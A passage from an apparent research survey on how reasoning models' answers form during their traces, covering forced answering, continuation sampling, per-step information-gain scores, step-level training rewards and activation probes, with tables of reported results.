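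The second insertion was a statement that an earlier step was wrong and that the solution would be redone, with no alternative answer named. Forced answers were still right 91.7% of the time, and continuations did as well as before. The damage in the first experiment therefore came mainly from the named answer, much like the effect of the closing sentences in *The Last Word Often Wins*.

The recovery rate may not hold in other settings. The model had already reached the right answer at each of these prefixes. Zhou and colleagues also tested only mathematics, where the model could check a result by redoing the work. A hint about a historical fact would be harder to check.

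### Continuing compared with starting again

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, roughly interpret high continuation accuracy as a sign that the prefix already contains the answer. They compared a forced answer with eight free continuations from the same prefix, and called an answer recoverable if at least six of the eight were right. After 10% of the trace on MATH-500, Qwen3-32B had a recoverable answer on 70% of problems but gave a correct forced answer on only 34%. For the larger gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 92% and 22%. The gap between the two measures fell below five percentage points by 70% of the way through the trace.

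In one problem, the task was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. All eight continuations from the 10% point reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. In another, the task was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))) for f(x) = 2ˣ, which is 256. The forced answer was 4, an intermediate value. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the answer before it can output it.

A simpler explanation is that the model solved the problem during the continuation. Wang and Zhu's results on MATH-500 support this: eight attempts from scratch scored only 1.4 points lower than eight continuations from the 10% point. In a finer test on 50 problems, agreement among continuations had reached 90% after 2% of the trace, which is too early for much of a solution to exist. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fresh attempts were 14 to 20 points less accurate than the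 method that used prefixes, so the earlier reasoning did contribute there.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) made the comparison with fresh attempts more exact by matching total tokens. If a 2,000-token prefix gets 1,000 more tokens, the fair comparison is a fresh attempt with 3,000. Without this control, a model may appear to have a breakthrough when the remaining work first fits into the tokens allowed. The small model Ministral-3 3B solved none of a group of problems from scratch with 1,024 tokens, but 79% of them with 8,192.

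Bulut tested two small models on 89 problems each, making 178 cases. Only one had a prefix that, by his standard, fresh computation could not replace. The standard required continuations from the prefix to succeed at least 75% of the time, to beat a fresh attempt with the same total budget by at least 50 percentage points, and to succeed where a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens fell short. Such prefixes may be more common than 1 in 178, because in 84 cases the model never solved the problem reliably and in another 43 it needed a prefix of at most 16 tokens.

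Prefixes still saved work. In all nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly for a long prefix, continuing from the prefix beat starting again, by a median of 31 points. The model had done useful reasoning, but it could usually have reproduced that reasoning given more tokens.

### Why accuracy seems to fall as traces get longer

Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of tokens a model has used, and the curve often falls at long lengths. Each point usually averages only the traces still running, and that group changes as traces finish, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that continuing damages answers.

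If three of four running traces hold a correct answer, accuracy is 75%. When two of the correct ones finish, one right and one wrong remain, so accuracy among the running traces falls to 50% even though no answer has become worse. Much the same happens with real traces, because those on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly.

Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Let M(T) be the accuracy of forced answers at T tokens among traces still running at that point, and let U be a later point. Then M(U) − M(T) is the sum of

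- the within-trace change, which is the accuracy at U minus the accuracy at T, both for the traces still running at U;
- the composition change, which is the accuracy at T of the traces still running at U, minus the accuracy at T of all the traces running at T.

In the imaginary case, the within-trace change is 0 and the composition change is −25 points. The table gives the real changes on MATH-500 between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, summed over 512-token intervals.

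| Model | Change in the curve (points) | Within-trace change | Composition change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

The traces that kept running improved in every model. Five of the six curves still fell, because the traces that finished had been more accurate than the ones that remained. This is compatible with the average loss of 3.6 points at correct prefixes, since long traces often hold wrong answers that the model later fixes.

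The evidence is weaker at greater lengths. When Zhou and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for R1-Distill-1.5B, the curve fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 tokens and the new limit. The within-trace change was +7.9, with an interval from −4.4 to +21.8, so a small decline remains possible. None of their models had more than 8 billion parameters.

They also checked the pattern without forcing answers mid-trace, by sorting traces by total length and scoring the final answers. For R1-Distill-1.5B, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens across all traces, but by only 2.4 points among traces that ended naturally. Most of the apparent penalty for length came from traces that hit the limit before the model finished.

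### Following every possible answer

Continuation accuracy measures only the probability of the correct answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues instead estimate the whole continuation distribution, which is the probability of each possible eventual answer given the prefix. Every 16 tokens, they sample 16 continuations and count the answers. The martingale rule applies to each answer separately, so if the probabilities were exact, nobody could predict from the prefix which answer's probability would rise on average.

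Here is an invented trajectory for a problem with two candidate answers, 12 and 18.

| Prefix | Probability of 12 | Probability of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues describe a trajectory like this with four kinds of measure.

- Exploration is the effective number of answers still in contention, exp(H), where H = −Σ p(a) log p(a) is the entropy of the distribution. Two equally likely answers give 2. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.38.
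- Revision counts how often the leading answer changes and how often an earlier leader returns. Here the lead changes once, at prefix 2, and 12 never regains it.
- Motion adds up the distance between neighbouring distributions, where distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The steps here are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, for a total of 0.9. The distance from start to finish is 0.7, so the path is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, direct.
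- Commitment is the earliest point from which one answer keeps a probability above a threshold until the end. With the researchers' threshold of 0.8, it comes at prefix 3, three-quarters of the way through.

Prefixes 1 and 3 have the same entropy, but the most probable answer is 12 at prefix 1 and 18 at prefix 3. A study that recorded only entropy would miss this change. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared traces from different models on the same question and found that traces with similar entropy throughout could still have different leading answers.

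They also classify traces by when the correct answer leads, meaning that it has the highest probability or ties for it.

| Final answer | When the correct answer leads | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Throughout | Stable success |
| Right | At the start and end, but not throughout | Detour success |
| Right | At the end but not at the start | Rescue |
| Right | Not at the end | Fragile success |
| Wrong | Never | Never discovered |
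| Wrong | At the start but not at the end | Escape |
| Wrong | Only in between | Failed rescue |
| Wrong | At the end | Stochastic miss |

Fragile successes and stochastic misses can occur because the model samples its answer and may not produce the most likely one. In escapes and failed rescues, more reasoning moved the model away from the right answer. Across 16 open-weight models and four sets of questions, models with similar accuracy could have quite different mixtures of these types.

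When a model was highly accurate on a task, its traces tended to have fewer answers in contention, fewer changes in the leading answer and earlier commitment. Models tuned to follow instructions differed from their untuned versions in the same ways. But traces from one model on one task varied more than the averages for different models or tasks, so a model has no characteristic way of reaching its answers.

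Sampling error accounts for some of the measured movement. If a model stayed equally likely to give either of two answers, two sets of 16 continuations would produce estimates of an answer's probability that differed by 0.14 on average, and the apparent leader could easily switch. The results also provide little evidence about very long traces, because the researchers set a limit of 600 tokens and only one of the 16 models was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

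Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, used longer traces and a much smaller sample. They divided each trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and generated one continuation from each division. They tested seven open-weight models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME competition. On problems a model solved, the continuations' answers often converged quickly. On problems it got wrong, the answers tended to keep changing and had higher entropy on average. Sometimes the original trace ended on a wrong answer even though most continuations from earlier points reached the right one.

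Taking the most frequent answer instead of the original final answer raised accuracy by up to 13 points on the 2024 problems and 10 points on the 2025 problems. It lowered accuracy in two comparisons, by 7 and 3 points. Each year's set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 13 points means four more correct answers.

The gain does not show that the model had found those answers earlier and then lost them. Hammoud and colleagues gave every continuation a new allowance of 8,192 tokens, so a continuation from late in a trace had more total tokens available than the original attempt. They also compared a vote among many answers with a single answer. Voting among any repeated attempts might have produced some of the improvement, but they did not test this by running fresh attempts with the same budget.

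### What each measurement costs

Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 48 tokens for each forced answer, so forcing an answer at all eight checkpoints in a 4,096-token trace generates at most 384 new tokens. Sampling four continuations from each checkpoint could generate 57,344, about 150 times as many, if every continuation ran until the whole trace reached 4,096 tokens.

The number of tokens sampled also rises roughly with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more prefixes and the continuations are longer on average. With a prefix every 16 tokens and 16 continuations from each, a trace of 600 tokens requires 624 continuations. If each continuation ends where the original trace did, the model generates about 185,000 tokens in total.

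Wang and Zhu reduced the computation by using only nine prefixes and stopping at the earliest one where enough continuations agreed. They still generated three to five times as many tokens in total as the original trace contained.

Using fewer continuations makes each estimate less reliable. If the true continuation accuracy is 50%, four continuations will include at least three right answers 31% of the time, as Bulut points out. With eight, the margin of error is still about 30 points either way. The 379 prefixes in the study by Zhou and colleagues, with four continuations each, give a fairly precise average but leave much doubt about any one prefix.

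## How much does each step add?

An answer trajectory shows when a model's answer changes. To find out which steps are responsible, researchers compare the answer probabilities just before and just after each step. They usually call the difference the step's information gain, but papers define that term differently, and the definitions can rank the same steps in different orders.

### Three scores for the same step

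The entropy H = −Σ p(a) log p(a) measures how uncertain a distribution is. With base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit. Four equally likely answers give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and an answer with probability 1 gives 0. Papers that use natural logarithms report values about 0.69 times as large.

Writing pₜ for the probabilities after step t, the three common scores for that step are

- the entropy drop, Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ, which is positive if the model becomes more certain, whatever it becomes certain of;
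- the log-ratio, log₂ [pₜ(a) / pₜ₋₁(a)], which is positive if one chosen answer a becomes more likely;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old, Σ pₜ(a) log₂ [pₜ(a) / pₜ₋₁(a)], which is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise.

Here are the scores for the invented five-step trace from the earlier example of forced answering, in which the model favours A at first but answers B.

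| Step | Probability of B | Entropy drop | Log-ratio for B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.26 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.25 → 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.68 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

Step 3 adds the most when measured by the log-ratio or the divergence, because B overtakes A there. Step 4 adds the most when measured by entropy, although B was already far ahead. Step 2 makes the model more confident in A, which reduces entropy by a quarter of a bit but moves the model away from its eventual answer.

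The other two scores also have drawbacks. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 has a log-ratio of 3.3 bits, twice that of step 3, although the answer remains very unlikely. The divergence does not distinguish a step towards an answer from a step away from it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) add in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that changes in the probabilities of irrelevant answers can inflate it. If the probabilities are estimated by sampling, the divergence also becomes infinite when an answer appears in the samples taken after the step but not in those taken before it.

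Some papers measure uncertainty about the next token rather than the answer. *ETR* (2026) uses the entropy of the next token after each step, and *InfoDensity* (2026) averages token entropy over the step. A model can put high probability on one answer while spreading probability over many ways to word its next sentence, so these scores may have little to do with the answer.

### Choosing the target answer

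The log-ratio can be taken towards the correct answer, to measure progress on the problem, or towards the model's eventual answer, to measure how much each step contributed to that answer, right or wrong. If A were correct in the example, step 2 would score +0.46 towards the correct answer and step 3 would score −2.46, so the step that did most to produce the model's answer would also have the worst score. Scoring towards the correct answer requires an answer key, and scoring towards the eventual answer requires a finished trace. Only the entropy drop and the divergence can be computed while the model is still writing.

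Du and colleagues score each step separately for each target. They sample 50 continuations from every prefix and measure how much the step changes the share that reach the target, without taking logarithms. In one of their traces, two similar sentences begin with "Alternatively" and suggest looking for an error. The first left the chance of reaching the eventual answer unchanged. The second led the model to find a sign error in a point's coordinates and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

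They call a step consequential if it very probably changes that chance by more than 10 percentage points. With 50 continuations, the difference between two estimates near 50% has a standard error of 10 points, so comparing two neighbouring prefixes can't reliably detect a change of that size. They look instead for lasting shifts across many prefixes. By this standard, about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps on mathematics problems were consequential with its thinking mode off, and fewer with it on.

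Reading a trace is a poor substitute for measuring how much each step adds. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps, and the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10–20% of it on traces that ended in a correct one. The researchers suspect that the better result comes partly from an easy clue, because the consequential step in a wrong trace is often the one that states the answer.

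Step scores can also show the effect of a hint. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, to judge who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time.

### From short explanations to long traces

Researchers were scoring individual reasoning steps before reasoning models existed. In *RECEVAL*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) set out to judge explanations without comparing them to a reference solution. They trained a small language model, T5-large, to predict an explanation's answer from the text so far, and scored each step by the log-ratio of the answer's probability with and without that step. The target was the answer the explanation gave, even if it was wrong.

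On a dataset of multi-step deductions, 73% of human-written explanations had a positive score at every step. When the researchers added a repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant sentence to explanations, only 35–39% passed the same test. They then scored runs of consecutive steps, because even a good explanation may need several steps to make progress. With runs of three, 92% of the human-written explanations passed, but so did 81–83% of those with an added sentence. Scoring longer runs therefore allows for preparatory steps but makes useless sentences harder to detect.

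Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, used the correct answer to look for the kind of step at which a model goes wrong. They trained a second model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from each prefix of the reasoning trace. A step's gain is the average increase in the log-probability the supervisor gives the correct answer when that step is added.

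In one test, Llama-3-8B received two numbers, x and y, each below 100,000, and calculated 3x, then 2y, then their sum. It got 3x right 80% of the time, 2y 98% and the sum 42%. The gains for the three steps were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, correctly identifying the addition as the weakest step. A classifier trained to predict whether the final answer would be right gave the same average probability, 0.24, after each of the three steps. Llama tended to fail when one number was large and the other small, so the classifier could predict failure from the question alone, and the steps did not improve its prediction.

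The method's results were less clear on PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people had marked each step. Correct steps gained 0.168 on average, but wrong steps gained 0.058, more than neutral steps (harmless but unhelpful), which averaged −0.011. When Ton and colleagues used the scores to classify individual steps as right or wrong, the scores were 74% accurate, compared with 69% for the classifier, but had about twice its false-positive rate.

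Both methods depend on a separately trained reader, so they measure what that reader can learn from a step. *Think or Not?* (2025) uses the reasoning model's own forced-answer probabilities instead. The researchers split traces from QwQ-32B into paragraphs and calculated the entropy drop and the log-ratio for the correct answer. (The published formula for the log-ratio has its fraction upside down, which would give a helpful step a negative score.)

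In traces that ended correctly, entropy fell and the probability of the correct answer rose. The gains shrank as the traces went on, and their timing depended on the task. On CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions, entropy dropped quickly at the start, and the model ended up more confident when it skipped its usual reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multi-subject exam, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, the change was gradual. On ProntoQA, which asks true-or-false logic questions, entropy rose before it fell. With two options, entropy rises as their probabilities approach 50:50, so a step that brings a confident wrong guess closer to 50:50 gets a negative score.

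### Steps that prepare for later ones

Suppose someone tosses two coins, and the answer to a puzzle is "yes" if exactly one shows heads. A trace gives the result of the first coin and then the second. After the first result, the chance of "yes" is still 50%, so that step scores zero and the second scores one bit. If the order is reversed, the scores swap, so whichever result comes last gets all the credit even though both are necessary.

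The same problem affects real traces. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), researchers forced 100 answers at every sentence and calculated the divergence between the answer distributions at neighbouring sentences. Sentences that carried out calculations shifted the answers most, but the researchers warn that earlier sentences may have already determined what those calculations would be. A sentence that chooses the right method can score close to zero, because a model forced to answer immediately can't apply the method first.

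Such a sentence scores differently when the score is based on continuations. If choosing the method makes success likely, the share of correct continuations rises at that sentence, and the calculation that follows may score zero because the model would have done it anyway. Du and colleagues describe a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from every prefix, so even a step that works out a necessary part of the expression scores zero. They accept this result because they want to know whether a step changed the model's chance of answering correctly. Someone deciding which sentences a reader needs would want a different measure.

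A step's score also depends on its size. When two steps are merged, their entropy drops and log-ratios add up, but their divergences do not. Steps 2 and 3 of the example have divergences of 0.07 and 1.02, but a single step covering both would have a divergence of 0.78, because it would skip the model's brief move towards A. Merging also makes high scores more common, since each step contains more work, so the share of important steps is hard to compare across studies.

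Step length can affect training too. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model using step scores. It reached 86.5% accuracy on MATH-500 with steps of about 350 tokens, compared with 79.3% when each step was a single sentence.

### What should happen on average

Suppose a model is equally likely to end with either of two answers, and its next sentence will change the odds to 80:20 in favour of one or the other. Entropy will fall from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, whichever answer the sentence favours. A single step can raise entropy, but entropy can't rise on average if the continuation distribution is exact. This is because the possible next distributions must average out to the present one (the martingale rule), and the entropy of that average is at least as high as the average of their entropies.

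The expected entropy drop, the expected divergence and the expected log-ratio for the eventual answer are all 0.28 bits here. Under these conditions the three scores are always equal on average, even though they differ on individual steps. This average is the mutual information between the next step and the eventual answer. *InfoPO* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that ask users questions, with the user's reply in place of the step and the agent's next action in place of the answer.

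A log-ratio towards one fixed answer behaves differently. If the first answer is correct, its log-ratio will be +0.68 after one sentence and −1.32 after the other. These average −0.32, even though the answer's average probability stays at 50%. Ton and colleagues prove that the expected gain towards the correct answer cannot be negative, but their proof averages over many problems and uses the true probability of each answer given the text. It does not cover a model's own probabilities or an average over selected steps, so the neutral steps could score below zero.

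Forced answers need not follow the martingale rule, so their entropy can rise on average. This appears to happen on ProntoQA. QwQ-32B eventually answered more than 99% of those questions correctly, so a continuation distribution would have had little uncertainty from the start. The rise must therefore be mostly in the uncertainty of the answers the model would give if interrupted. *Think or Not?* attributes it to early steps that open up more possibilities and reduce overconfidence.

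### Growing certain of the wrong answer

When a mistaken step makes a model more confident in a wrong answer, entropy falls, the divergence is large and the log-ratio for the eventual answer is positive. Only a score that tracks the probability of the correct answer shows that the step did harm. *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) uses the divergence to find critical steps, but it assumes that every step is correct, which excludes such mistakes.

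Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask when falling entropy indicates progress. Their condition is that the average log-ratio for the correct answer is positive across the steps that reduce entropy. Testing this at every step would have required too much computation, so they sampled continuations at checkpoints and calculated a correlation along each trace, which is positive when the correct answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls. The table shows seven of their 16 models on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition algebra (MATH).

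| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Most base models, which have learned only to predict text, did worse than versions with further training. On MATH, nine of the 16 models had negative correlations, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute to problems that were too hard for the models.

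That is hard to believe of R1-Distill-7B, which solved 93% of MATH-500 when Li and colleagues let it write up to 32,768 tokens. This may be because the study counts every output without a readable answer as the same "null" answer. If many continuations ran out of tokens, entropy would have fallen as "null" became more likely and the correct answer less likely. Either way, an operator who watches only entropy could mistake the change for progress.

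### Step scores as training rewards

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many traces and learns from a reward. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so useful and pointless steps in the same trace receive equal credit. The correct answer is known during training, so each step's log-ratio towards that answer is an obvious candidate for a finer reward.

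SWAP, a method from Li and colleagues, scores each step by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer above its previous highest value. Steps that don't exceed that value score zero. Only 4% of steps scored above 0.5. When a correct trace is longer than typical correct traces for the same problem, SWAP penalizes the extra length, mostly at steps with low gains. The table shows average results for R1-Distill-1.5B on six benchmarks.

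| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| Final answer, with a penalty on total length | 42.6 | 5,146 |
| Step scores only | 40.9 | 5,205 |
| Final answer and step scores | 45.7 | 6,613 |
| The same, with an evenly spread length penalty | 46.3 | 5,499 |
| The same, with the penalty on low-gain steps (SWAP) | 46.5 | 4,367 |

Step scores alone made the model less accurate. Directing the penalty at low-gain steps cut token use by a fifth compared with spreading it evenly, but hardly affected accuracy. The table does not include training on final answers with no length penalty, so it cannot show how much accuracy the step scores added. Li and colleagues made that comparison on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, where SWAP used 38% fewer tokens than ordinary training and was about as accurate (77.6% against 77.4%).

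They also checked whether the scores identify steps that matter. In 570 traces that had ended correctly, they deleted one step near the end and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points after they removed a high-scoring step, 5.5 after a random one and 1.3 after a low-scoring one. This is good evidence that the scores identify which late steps matter, but the test doesn't show whether they undervalue early steps that set up a solution.

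*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber et al., 2026) applies the log-ratio to 20 Questions. Each step is a question from the model and the reply it receives, and the target is the secret word. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the log-ratio as a reward for each step won 24.8% of its games, compared with 16.5% for one trained only on the games' results. For 4-billion-parameter models, the figures were 33.7% and 24.4%. Training collapsed when the researchers gave the step reward too much weight relative to winning.

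Replacing negative scores with zero made training more stable, but it lets a model earn credit twice for the same progress. In the five-step example, with B as the correct answer, the probability of B falls at step 2 and recovers at step 3. Replacing the negative score with zero gives a total reward of 1.94 bits, although the log-probability of B rose by only 1.68 bits overall. SWAP's rule gives 1.68 bits, because a step earns nothing for returning the probability to a level it had already reached.

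Both methods take their probabilities from the model being trained, so the measure changes as the model learns. *CIGPO* (2026), a method for agents that read evidence over several turns, avoids this by calculating the log-ratio with a frozen reference model.

Luck also adds noise, since a good question can get an uninformative reply and a poor one can happen to eliminate most of the possibilities. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained models on a similar guessing game and compared rewarding the gain that actually occurred with rewarding the gain expected over all possible replies. Rewarding expected gain raised the success rate on animals from 34.0% to 43.3%, and it also worked better on plants and countries, which the models had not trained on. On celebrities, it lowered the success rate from 23.3% to 17.3%.

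## What can probes read in the middle of a trace?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model writes its trace and estimates something about the answer, such as which option the model will eventually choose. Unlike forced answering, probing doesn't interrupt the model, and it takes much less computation than sampling continuations.

### Building a probe

Boppana and colleagues used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b generated for MMLU-Redux questions. They recorded the activations at every layer for every token and labelled each trace with the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct. They trained probes to predict these labels from the activations, then tested them on 528 new questions.

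A fair test of a probe uses questions that were not in its training data. All the activations from one trace share a label and resemble each other, so a probe trained on the first half of a trace could predict the label of the second half from that resemblance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore divides the questions into five groups and tests a probe on each group after training it on the other four.

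The simplest probe reads one token. If h is the token's activation vector at some layer, a linear probe gives option a the score

z(a) = w(a) · h + b(a).

Here w(a) is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b(a) is a learned constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The scores for the four options become probabilities the same way the logits do in forced answering. A yes-or-no question needs only one score, and the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

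An attention probe reads the whole prefix. Boppana and colleagues use a design from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which has two learned vectors. The first, q, determines how much each token counts, and the second, v, reads the evidence from it:

α(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ exp(q · h(s)), with the sum over every token s in the prefix

z = Σ α(t) (v · h(t)), with the sum over every token t in the prefix.

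This version answers a yes-or-no question. For four options, a probe can use a separate v for each.

Suppose a prefix has three tokens and the attention probe estimates whether the eventual answer will be B. If q · h is 0, 2 and 0, the tokens' weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If v · h is 0, 3 and −1, the weighted total is about 2.25, which gives B a probability of about 0.90. A probe that applied the same v to the last token alone would get −1, a probability of 0.27, because it would leave out the second token, which contains the evidence for B.

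### Why one token may not be enough

Boppana and colleagues trained each probe on random prefixes of different lengths so that it would work anywhere in a trace. They trained one probe per layer and reported the best. For DeepSeek-R1, the attention probe predicted the eventual answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in each trace and then over questions. The best linear probe reached 31.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

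A transformer doesn't need to keep its answer in every token's activations. Attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens, so the answer may be readable at the end of a calculation and absent at the next comma. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the information changes at particular tokens and that a probe has to locate them. Their linear probe did slightly better near the end of the trace, but it was never accurate.

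Some of the gap may come from training, because the researchers gave the linear probe the settings they had tuned for the attention probe. These settings matter a great deal, since the attention probe itself scored only 25.5% when its learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) was a hundred times smaller. A linear probe with its own tuning might have done better, though probably not enough to close the 56-point gap.

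As a control, they trained an attention probe on randomly assigned labels, and it scored 28.2%. They take this as evidence that the probe reads the answer from the activations and doesn't work it out by itself. But random labels contain no pattern to learn, so even a probe that could solve the questions would fail on new questions. The probe's simplicity is better evidence, since a weighted average of activations is unlikely to be able to solve exam questions.

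In DeepSeek-R1, probes could read the answer from about layer 20 to layer 60. The pattern was less regular in the smaller distilled models. All but a few of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed, and Boppana and colleagues suspect unstable training. A failed probe at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks the answer.

### Calibration and transfer

A probe is calibrated if the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The best probes for DeepSeek-R1 were close to this on both MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. A calibrated probe should still be wrong about one time in ten when its confidence is 90%, so the Python question, on which the model later changed its answer, is not by itself evidence against the probe.

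The GPQA results came from probes trained only on MMLU-Redux, which was possible because both sets of questions have four options. Accuracy fell to 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b, and the gpt-oss probe became overconfident. Further training on 19 GPQA questions raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the researchers used the original probes. But this extra training used the very low learning rate that had left the MMLU probes at chance, so it may have barely changed the weights.

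The probe's lower accuracy on GPQA could mean that the answer takes longer to form on hard questions, or that the probe reads unfamiliar material badly. For gpt-oss-120b, some evidence supports the second explanation. When the probe and the forced answer disagreed, the probe was right more often on MMLU, but the forced answer was right more often on GPQA. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this may be because the probe transfers poorly to GPQA.

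### Predicting whether an answer is right

Probes can predict different things from the same activations. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) predicts whether the model will call a tool, and *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) forecasts the model's final behaviour token by token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, predict whether an answer the model has just reached is correct. A correctness probe like this works for any kind of answer because it doesn't have to identify the answer.

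They divided each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged pieces until each contained an intermediate answer. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted that answer and judged it against the correct one. The probe read the last layer's activations at the last token of each piece. Its formula is

p = σ(ReLU(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂),

where W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are learned, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ converts the result into a probability. In many cases, the search for the best settings removed the middle layer and left a linear probe. A single token was enough here, probably because the researchers always read it just after an answer.

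Most intermediate answers were correct (77% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH), so a probe that labelled every answer correct would look accurate. The AUC is a better measure. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between the probe's confidence and the share of answers that were correct, after grouping predictions by confidence.

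| Training questions | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic (logic questions) | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on mathematics did poorly on logic. On AIME, the probe trained on logic ranked answers well but was badly calibrated, so an operator who used its confidence as a threshold would be misled.

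Zhang and colleagues report AUCs above 0.7 and calibration errors below 0.1 across all six models they tested, but their tables include exceptions, such as the AUC of 0.67 mentioned above and calibration errors of up to 0.14. The highest AUC, above 0.9, was for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, where the test covered only 25 problems.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict correctness before the model had written the answer. On MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, about 69% halfway through, and highest at the end, at 79%. They conclude that early activations already contain information about the coming answer. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the answers were correct, so the AUC of 0.84 at the end is better evidence that the probe reads something useful.

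The signal a correctness probe reads may not be a check of the answer. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so a probe that detected only problem difficulty would also get an AUC above 0.5. Subhnil (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, points out that a wrong answer can come from a problem beyond the model's ability, an unlucky attempt, or one bad step in an otherwise sound trace. Correctness labels don't distinguish between these causes. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a correctness probe with its score cutoff set at the midpoint missed 81% of the failed traces that a single step had ruined. No single probe located the bad step better than a rule that used only the length of the trace.

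Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning traces. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens a model's ability to check itself. But the comparison was uneven, because Llama provided only one example per problem. Its probe had at most 1,000 examples to learn from, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe.

### Passing guesses and final ones

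Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise how far the model has got towards its answer. They took the labels from forced answering. Let p₀ be the model's confidence in its forced answer with no reasoning and pₙ its confidence after the full trace. The threshold is halfway between them:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀).

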